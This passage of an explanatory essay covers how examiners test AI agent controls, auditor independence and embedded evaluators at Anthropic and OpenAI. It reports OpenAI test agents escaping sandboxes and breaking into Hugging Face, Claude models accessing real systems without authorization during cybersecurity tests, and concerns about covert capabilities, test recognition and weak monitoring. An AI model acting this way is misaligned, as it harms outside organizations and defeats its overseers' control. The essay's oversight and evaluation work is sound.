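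The estimate is also uncertain because the numbers are small. If each region accounts for half of the retailer's 190,000 small-refund decisions a month, the rates come from about 114 and 57 wrongful refunds in the north, and 105 and 86 in the south. If those refunds were independent events, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 0.1 to 7.9 fewer per 10,000 decisions, so one month of data barely excludes no effect. With three months on each side and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.7 to 6.3. The real uncertainty is larger because one gang can file dozens of claims, so the refunds are not independent.

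The retailer could get a better answer by dividing the country into 40 delivery areas and drawing lots to decide which ones start the check first. A manager's worries about a particular region then wouldn't influence the order, and a change of courier in one area would affect the result less.

Even a real effect may not justify the control. If the check prevented 4 wrongful refunds per 10,000 small refunds, it would prevent about 76 a month across the country. If it also mistakenly delayed 1 percent of all small refunds, that would be 1,900 delays a month, or 25 for each wrongful refund prevented. The retailer might accept this if each delay lasted an hour, but not if it lasted two weeks.

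### Switching a control off

When a control already runs everywhere, the examiner has no region without it to use for comparison, but can ask the company to switch it off briefly. This is the most direct test of whether the control is substantive.

For example, a supervisor at the retailer has to approve every goodwill voucher of up to $20 that the agent offers. The company could suspend this step on 10 randomly chosen days out of 20. Suppose supervisors refuse about 10 of 300 vouchers on a normal day, and 10 more vouchers go out on each day the step is suspended. The control is substantive, because it stops vouchers that the agent would otherwise issue. But if investigators conclude that customers deserved 8 of those 10 vouchers, blocking the other 2 saves the company at most $40 a day, and reviewing all 300 at 30 seconds each takes supervisors two and a half hours.

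This test is acceptable because only the company can lose money, and not much of it. Like a test with planted violations, it still needs a cap and someone who can end it early. The company should not remove a control when the harm would fall on people who haven't agreed to it, when the harm would be irreversible, or when a law or contract requires the control. For example, it should not turn off approval for deleting customer records to measure how many are lost. It can study that control more safely by keeping it on, recording what the agent asks to delete, and working out what would have been lost.

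Turning a control off briefly can underestimate its effect if it works by deterrence. If fraudsters don't know that the approval step is off, they won't send more claims that week, though they might after a month. Similarly, an agent that has stopped requesting certain actions because reviewers always refuse them might not start again during a short test.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

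Companies often argue more simply that nothing has gone wrong. The strength of that argument depends on how often the control faced a real challenge.

A year without harm is weak evidence that a control works if the agent rarely attempts harm. Suppose the agent has a 20 percent chance each year of attempting something seriously harmful, and that a substantive control would stop the attempt 95 percent of the time and a ceremonial one 10 percent of the time. The chance of a year without harm is then 99 percent with the substantive control (1 − 0.2 × 0.05) and 82 percent with the ceremonial one (1 − 0.2 × 0.9). The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a year without harm raises the probability that the control is substantive from 50 percent to only about 55 percent. If the agent made 20 attempts a year, the ceremonial control would almost certainly let at least one through, so a year without harm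 would be excellent evidence that the control is substantive.

A lack of recorded incidents can also mean that nobody was checking for them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, or automated filter, related to chemical and biological weapons. The company hadn't noticed the gap before and retroactively made its earlier risk rating less favorable. Anyone who took a clean record from those eleven months as evidence that the filter worked would have been wrong, whether or not anybody exploited the gap.

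The hardest case is an agent that has done no serious harm because it isn't yet capable of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers this possibility for the company's own models and includes a long argument about misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic bases its case on three main claims. It says its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being caught, and are probably not severely misaligned in ways the company doesn't know about. It also says safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Anthropic is less confident about safeguards in the worst case, where severe misalignment affects all of a model's behavior and nobody has noticed. In that case, the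 company considers it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be mitigated.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker in light of examples it had left out of the public version.

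The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's review.

The two sides agree on the rating but disagree about the reasons for it, which affect how long the rating will last. If a model does no harm because it can't, its record is almost no evidence about whether it would cause harm if it could, or whether the monitoring would catch it. Suppose the retailer's agent has never split a refund to avoid a reviewer because its current AI model can't plan that far ahead. When the retailer installs a more capable model, the agent's years of good behavior will do little to predict what it does next.

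That kind of reassurance may not hold for much longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges much of this uncertainty. Among other limitations, it says its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may change suddenly in capability as they grow, and may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

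In Anthropic's defense, a risk that is low because the models are limited is still low. Its safeguards may be better than METR could tell from a written report, but the absence of a catastrophe can't establish how well they work. Planting violations and checking whether the monitors catch them would provide better evidence.

### Incidents as unplanned tests

Examiners can learn from real incidents how controls perform in conditions that nobody would have had permission to test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments intended to isolate each agent. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the incident together. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200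 of these agents had been in contact with one another between July 7 and July 13. The sandboxes had therefore failed to isolate the agents from each other as well as from the outside world.

OpenAI reported the break-in publicly, but X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) describes officials as having been caught by surprise, which is a poor sign for whatever monitoring was in place. An examiner should establish who noticed the break-in first and how long it took. The monitoring worked as a backup to the failed isolation if it alerted the company while the agents were still active, but not if the company had to learn of the break-in from the victim.

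On August 18, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. This is a sacrifice, but an examiner would still have to test whether the new isolation holds. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The investigations would try to find out what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them.

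Anthropic made a similar mistake about isolation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access to the open internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner, so one bad assumption affected several evaluations.

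*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these incidents were best understood as misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter's claim, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The configuration error explains how Claude could reach real systems. To learn why it attacked them, investigators need to examine what it believed about its situation and whether it continued after seeing signs that the systems were real. An examiner should therefore record the failed control and the agent's behavior as separate findings, because fixing the network settings won't change the agent.

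### Reading incident counts

Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three to four within weeks because it searched more transcripts, not because the agents had become more dangerous. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

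The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The first search gives a rate of about 2 incidents per 100,000 transcripts, and the larger one gives less than 1 per 100 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, largely because the larger search included a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work. A rate is useful only if the examiner knows how many of the transcripts gave the agent a chance to do harm.

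The wider search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is so few that the search could still miss up to 53 percent of such incidents, by the formula for clean samples. The search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of harm.

Better detection can make a safer company look worse. Suppose the retailer reports 20 bypasses one year and 36 the next. An examiner can estimate the real numbers by planting harmless bypasses each year and seeing what share the company's monitoring finds:

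estimated bypasses = reported bypasses ÷ share of planted bypasses found

If the monitoring found 10 of 50 planted cases in the first year and 30 of 50 in the second, the estimates are 20/0.2 = 100 and 36/0.6 = 60. Reports rose by 80 percent while bypasses fell by 40 percent. A regulator who punished the company for the increase would teach it to stop looking. (These estimates assume that real bypasses are about as easy to find as the planted ones.)

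When planting cases is impractical, comparing two separate sources can help estimate the total number of bypasses. Suppose a search of the logs finds 30 bypasses in a quarter and customer complaints reveal 20, of which 12 were also in the logs. The log search therefore found 60 percent of the bypasses that customers reported. If it found the same share of all bypasses, there were about 30/0.6 = 50, including 12 that neither source revealed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many appear in a second catch. The estimate is too low when both sources tend to reveal the same obvious cases, and both will miss a bypass that leaves no log entry and upsets no customer.

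## Who does the examining, and with what access

These tests depend on an examiner who wants to know the answer and can get the evidence. But the company often chooses the examiner, pays her and decides which records she sees. Her report can then be a formality, like an approval step that never refuses anything.

### Audits for show

The accounting scholar Michael Power made this argument about auditing in general in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, although there was little evidence about what it achieved. An auditor can't easily judge whether a lecture was good, so she checks whether the university has a system for monitoring lectures. The university responds by producing the records that this check requires. People who read the audit report feel reassured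 but seldom know how much work the auditor did, and when an audit misses a scandal, they usually demand more audits.

Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. Sometimes an organization sets up an office to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In other cases, people across the organization spend their time on whatever the auditors count.

An examiner of agents can easily slip into this kind of auditing and examine only the paperwork around a control. She could spend years confirming that the retailer has a procedure for reviewing its agent's logs, and that somebody signed the form every Friday, without opening a log.

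Power's book interprets a trend but doesn't measure how often audits are empty. An experiment in western India measured this for one kind of audit and tested a fix.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits the plant three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm. The rules include some safeguards: a firm can audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it can lose its license for filing false reports.

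*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for these audits, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The researchers therefore had reason to doubt the audits before their study began, since some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

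The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. They chose about half at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
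- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the rechecks earned more.

The other plants kept the old arrangement. Toward the end of the second year, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of those plants, without warning the plants' auditors that this might happen.

These rechecks showed how inaccurate the old audits were. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, while the rechecks put 19 percent there. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, and the rechecks found 59 percent. If the audit readings had clustered just under the limit because plants aimed to stay barely legal, the rechecks would have shown the same cluster.

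Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since the new auditors still put 39 percent of plants just under the smoke limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

If auditors' mistakes all favored the plant, these figures suggest that about 66 percent of the readings reported as within the limit really were within it under the old arrangement (55.7/84.5), and about 92 percent under the new one (61.5/66.9).

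In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Firms in this position reported more pollution at the plants they didn't depend on for business, so the change wasn't simply due to honest firms joining the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes violations. It warned of closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. When the researchers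 capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### What carries over to AI agents

Nobody can say which of the four parts produced the effect, because the researchers introduced them together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Some would probably fail alone. For instance, an auditor paid from a central pool still has a reason to be lenient if the plant can pick its auditor. Reported pollution jumped at the plants in the new scheme just when the bonus for accuracy began, which hints that the bonus mattered. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so another change at the same time may have caused the jump.

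The rechecks seem the easiest part to borrow. A second examiner could repeat one in five of the first examiner's tests on the retailer's agent, without telling the first examiner which ones. This might work better than it did in Gujarat, where pollution could change between two visits. A payment record from March will be the same in May, so if two examiners disagree about whether the payment had an approval, one of them has made a mistake.

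An examiner can also look for results that cluster just inside a limit. If the retailer promises to answer agent alerts within 30 minutes, and most of the logged response times fall between 27 and 30, somebody may be filling in the times afterward.

Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy for the most advanced AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and far fewer organizations can assess a frontier model. Plenty of accounting firms could check a refund agent, though. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to learn a client's business, as they probably would with AI developers.

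The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided audits. Around 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no report in a typical year. Similarly, an agent missing from a company's inventory will not be examined, however honest the examiner is.

Letting a company choose which examiner's report to publish can weaken the evidence, even if every examiner is honest. In the earlier invented example, 90 percent of companies with substantive controls pass the test, as do 10 percent of those with ceremonial controls, so one pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose a company can hire three examiners, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only the best report. A company with ceremonial controls now has a 27 percent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9³), and the ratio falls to about 3.7. If the probability of substantive controls was 50 percent beforehand, the published pass raises it to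 79 percent, compared with 90 percent when there is only one examiner. With ten examiners, it would rise to only 61 percent. So it's worth asking a company which other examiners it hired and what happened to their reports.

### Factory auditors who come back

Factors other than money also influence what auditors report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzes 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. One large auditing company did all of them, checking for child labor, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and similar violations. The study compares audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

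Factory auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8 percent fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand buying the goods paid, and 4 percent fewer when someone on the team had audited that factory before. Teams found about one more violation for every seven extra training courses, but a graduate degree made no clear difference. All-female teams reported about 6 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7 percent more. More experienced teams also found more, though each extra year added less.

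These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat. The two studies measure different things, but one possible reason is that factories in this study rarely chose the auditor, even when they paid. If so, the power to choose and dismiss an examiner may matter more than the fee.

The study counts reported violations, and nobody checked afterward which reports were right. Some of the extra violations may have been trivial or mistaken. Still, who pays for a visit doesn't change whether a fire exit is blocked, so the effect of payment, at least, is hard to defend.

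An examiner who tested the retailer's payment service last year knows where the old pilot account was, while a newcomer may take weeks to find it. But the returning examiner may look only where she found problems before. Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors regularly. A team could keep one examiner from the previous year, replace the rest, and have a newcomer choose the test cases.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

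An examination ordered by a regulator can still depend on what the company says. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The FTC's order required Facebook to have an outside assessor examine its privacy program every two years for 20 years.

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls. For February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance. But in December 2015, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In her 2018 paper *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, Megan Gray pointed out that the FTC's orders called for "assessments", not audits, and that assessors could base their conclusions on statements by the company's managers,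 the weakest kind of evidence in the audit standards.

The FTC changed the terms in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. Under the new order, the assessor has to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and can't rely primarily on what management says. Facebook still pays the assessor, but the FTC can approve or remove them, so Facebook can't count on keeping an assessor whose results it likes.

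### METR inside Anthropic

AI developers have recently begun to let outside examiners work inside their offices. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its risk reports. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

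*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article, gives the fullest press account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

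Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on site at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of its report, which METR read, the company thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Outsiders couldn't have learned this from the published version.

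Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR might have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

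Gyges seems right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners home, because the law puts them there. METR is in a much better financial position than an auditor in Gujarat. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill. But it would lose its access, which may matter more to a research group than a fee. METR has so far been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions, including doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's response to a much more damaging publication would be a better test of the arrangement than its terms.

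### OpenAI's pilots

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access as well. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope. The evaluators publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

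Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They also get selected tests, a large number of transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person on the team. It provides computing, equipment and a place to work, but does not otherwise pay Transluce.

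Transluce controls what its report says, with two limits. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover most of what an assessor needs inside access to see. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. OpenAI's board still gets the full report through its Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

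The limit on internal models is serious. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. Embedding is therefore most useful for internal models, but the public may hear less about them than about any others.

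Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader pilot, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The pilot covers training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the limits of its work publicly. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, so the finding about returning auditors might apply, but their earlier joint research included unflattering results about OpenAI's models.

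NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them and the partners are credible, but concludes that they don't fulfill the promise. He hopes they will lead to something that does, and Transluce expects a deeper assessment in early 2027.

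| | Gujarat, after the reform | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | The researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays? | A central pool | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free model use | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| What may the examiner see? | The plant and its pollution | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | An agreed list, with more on request |
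| Who may publish? | The auditor reports to the regulator | METR, with redactions in set categories | Transluce, with broader redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Can the company dismiss the examiner? | No | Apparently yes, since the arrangement is voluntary | It doesn't need to, since the pilot ends after six weeks |

None of the AI arrangements includes the unannounced rechecks that Gujarat used. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If only one team can run a test, others can't check whether that team ran it well.

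### The case for redaction

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong. A report on the retailer might reveal that the payment service adds up refunds by day and so misses those spread over a week. Publishing that before the engineers fix it would make fraud easier.

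Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding evidence, but it can overlap with safety. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how fast Anthropic's models are improving, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable if faster AI development is the danger. But the redaction also helps Anthropic commercially, and a reader can't tell which motive prevailed.

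So even narrow categories can remove the most important evidence. Outsiders then have to trust METR's estimate without seeing all the evidence behind it. That is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone, provided METR saw the evidence and was free to object.

An examiner can reduce the harm redactions do by agreeing on the categories before anyone knows the results, as METR and Anthropic did. The examiner can also state how much the company removed and whether this changed what a reader would conclude. Somebody independent should get the full version. OpenAI's board committee is a start, but its members oversee the company being examined, so a regulator or a second evaluator would be better. If a flaw can be fixed, delaying publication is better than redacting the finding permanently. The retailer might get 30 days to correct the sum, after which the examiner publishes the finding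 whether or not the fix is ready.

A company's right to approve what an examiner discloses is more worrying than a right to redact information in set categories. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose. An examiner who needs such approval should at least say so at the top of the report.

### How much access each test needs

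Before starting, an examiner should check whether the access she has been offered is enough to answer her questions. The table lists the minimum access each earlier test requires and the conclusion she should not draw without it.

| Test | Minimum access | Without it, don't conclude that |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the policy into a testable claim | Policies, contracts, list of permitted exceptions | the company has promised anything specific |
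| Judging the design and finding bypasses on paper | System diagrams, settings and permissions, and the engineers who know them | the control would work if it ran as described |
| Checking the inventory of agents | Access-key records, payment accounts and cloud bills | the control covers every agent |
| Matching outcomes to approvals, and sampling | Production records, taken directly from the system that holds them | the control ran all year, or bypasses are rare |
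| Planting violations | Written permission to test the live system, and its records afterward | the control would stop a violation that hasn't happened yet |
| Testing human reviewers | Individual decisions with times, and permission to plant bad requests | reviewers can tell good requests from bad |
| Testing the power to stop | Permission for an unannounced drill, plus incident records and messages | anyone can stop the agent, or would if it cost money |
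| Measuring harm | Loss or injury data, and a comparison with and without the control | the control reduces harm |

The examiner should query production records herself or watch someone do it. A spreadsheet of payment records, a test copy of the system or a tour of the monitoring room doesn't count as the access listed in the table.

For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A reviewer with this access can judge whether a company's argument makes sense and fits its internal documents, but can't establish that the monitoring the company describes ran every day.

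When a company refuses a level of access, the examiner can still report what she learned at the levels below it. Financial auditors have a formal version of this, the disclaimer of opinion, which states that they couldn't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. A disclaimer is better than a vague sentence such as "nothing came to our attention", which a reader could mistake for a pass. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, and other examiners could do the same.

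Suppose the retailer shows an examiner its policy and settings but won't let her query the payment processor. She might write: "The approval step, as configured on June 3, would hold refunds above $200 from the four agents we were shown. We asked for payment records for January to June, and the company declined. We have no opinion on whether large refunds were approved in that period, or on whether other agents can pay them."

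## How regulators can use the findings without rewarding paperwork

A regulator who receives an examiner's findings can order changes, fine the company, treat it more leniently because of the controls it has, or take no action. Companies learn from these decisions which controls are worth paying for. If regulators are more lenient with companies that have a policy, more companies will write policies, whether or not their agents behave any differently.

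### How a vague law becomes a checklist

Edelman, whose research on employment law came up earlier, gave the best-known account of how law can produce ceremony. It has four steps:

1. A legislature passes a vague law. The U.S. Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it, so employers couldn't be sure what they had to do.
2. Employers create visible structures to show that they are trying, such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Lawyers and personnel managers recommend these to one another, and they spread.
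3. People inside the organizations come to regard the structures as compliance.
4. Judges come to regard them as compliance too.

Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organizations that a law governs end up helping to decide what it means.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. A judge might merely mention an employer's grievance procedure or treat it as relevant to the case. The researchers were most interested in judges who deferred to it, meaning that they inferred fair treatment from the procedure's existence without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the person suing had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly.

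The study can't show how often deference led to the wrong result, since some of those grievance procedures presumably worked. But the second condition is worrying for agent controls, which outsiders can also rarely observe directly.

Suppose a new law requires "appropriate human oversight" of AI agents. Companies add approval steps, and consultants sell them. A few years later, a customer sues the hypothetical retailer over its refund agent, and the retailer shows the court its approval step. If the judge looks no further, she won't learn that the reviewers refused only 12 of the 40 bad requests in the examiner's test.

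A more specific law would help at the first step, though Wijen's argument about uniform rules is a reason not to specify everything. Regulators and courts can intervene more easily at the last step by asking for evidence that a control works before giving a company credit for it.

### Leniency for having a program

American law often reduces a company's liability if it had an "effective" compliance program when someone broke the rules. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) argued that the usual signs of an effective program are easy to imitate and that courts have trouble telling whether a program worked, particularly after a violation. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore buy a cheap program to reduce its liability and continue the misconduct.

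She also pointed out that the law treats companies without the standard structures harshly, so even an honest, well-run company has to pay for them in case an employee breaks the law anyway.

An invented example shows how leniency can change a company's choice of compliance program. Suppose a serious violation by an agent brings a $20 million fine. The yearly chance of a violation is 10 percent with no program or with one that exists only on paper, and 2 percent with one that works. The paper program costs $0.2 million a year and the working one $1.5 million. The table gives the company's expected yearly cost, fines plus program, in millions of dollars.

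| Regulator's rule | No program | Paper program | Working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine for everyone | 2.0 | 2.2 | **1.9** |
| Half the fine for any company with a program | 2.0 | **1.2** | 1.7 |
| Half the fine only if the program works | 2.0 | 2.2 | **1.7** |

With no leniency at all, the working program is slightly the cheapest choice. Leniency for any program makes the paper one cheapest by a wide margin, so the regulator would have done better to offer nothing. (Krawiec herself thought that most managers were sincerely committed to preventing violations, and these managers might pay for the working program regardless.)

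The standard reply is that without some credit, companies have less reason to look for their own violations, because searching creates evidence that a regulator can use against them. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman made this case in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), which Krawiec cites as an example of the view she opposes.

Suppose 100 of the retailer's unapproved refunds in a year break the law, at $10,000 each. If nobody at the retailer searches, the regulator finds 5 and the fines come to $50,000. If the retailer searches, it finds 60, and the regulator obtains the list and fines it $600,000. To make searching no more expensive than ignorance, the regulator would have to reduce the fines by about 92 percent. (This leaves out the cost of the search and the value of the violations it prevents.)

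The reply is right about the incentive, but that doesn't justify leniency for merely having a program. A regulator can give credit for violations that the company found, reported and fixed. A program that exists only on paper would get no credit because it finds no violations. This approach is consistent with the Justice Department's existing three questions about compliance programs, one of which is whether the program works in practice.

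Companies would adapt to this rule as well. The retailer might report 50 trivial violations to look diligent and omit ten serious ones. To discourage this, the regulator can check a sample of payments herself and withdraw the credit if she finds serious violations that the retailer knew about but didn't report.

### New York City's hiring law

Regulators can also fail to carry out their own rules. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144 of 2021, took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or rank job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to test whether the tool favors applicants of one sex, race or ethnicity. The employer must also post the results and notify applicants.

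For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer decides whether its use qualifies. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Some of those 373 employers may have used no such tool, some may never have heard of the law, and others may have had an audit and decided publishing it was too risky. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption.

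Fear of liability may explain part of the silence. The researchers calculate that fines under the law reach at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit might help somebody bring one. An employer may therefore prefer not to know what an audit would find, which is consistent with Arlen and Kraakman's argument.

The published audits are hard to interpret for the same reason. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio", which compares how often different groups succeed. If a tool advances 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common threshold for suspicion in American discrimination cases. Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them. The law doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer could post a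 very low one and still comply.

A law on agents could easily repeat the mistake about scope. If it covered only agents that act "without meaningful human involvement", a company could avoid the law by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also called the city's hotline to test whether complaints about hiring tools got through, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to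 complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The 17 problems are only potential violations, and a single company could account for several. But the 32 companies were probably among the more compliant, because they had all published something. Reviewing only them excluded every employer that had posted nothing.

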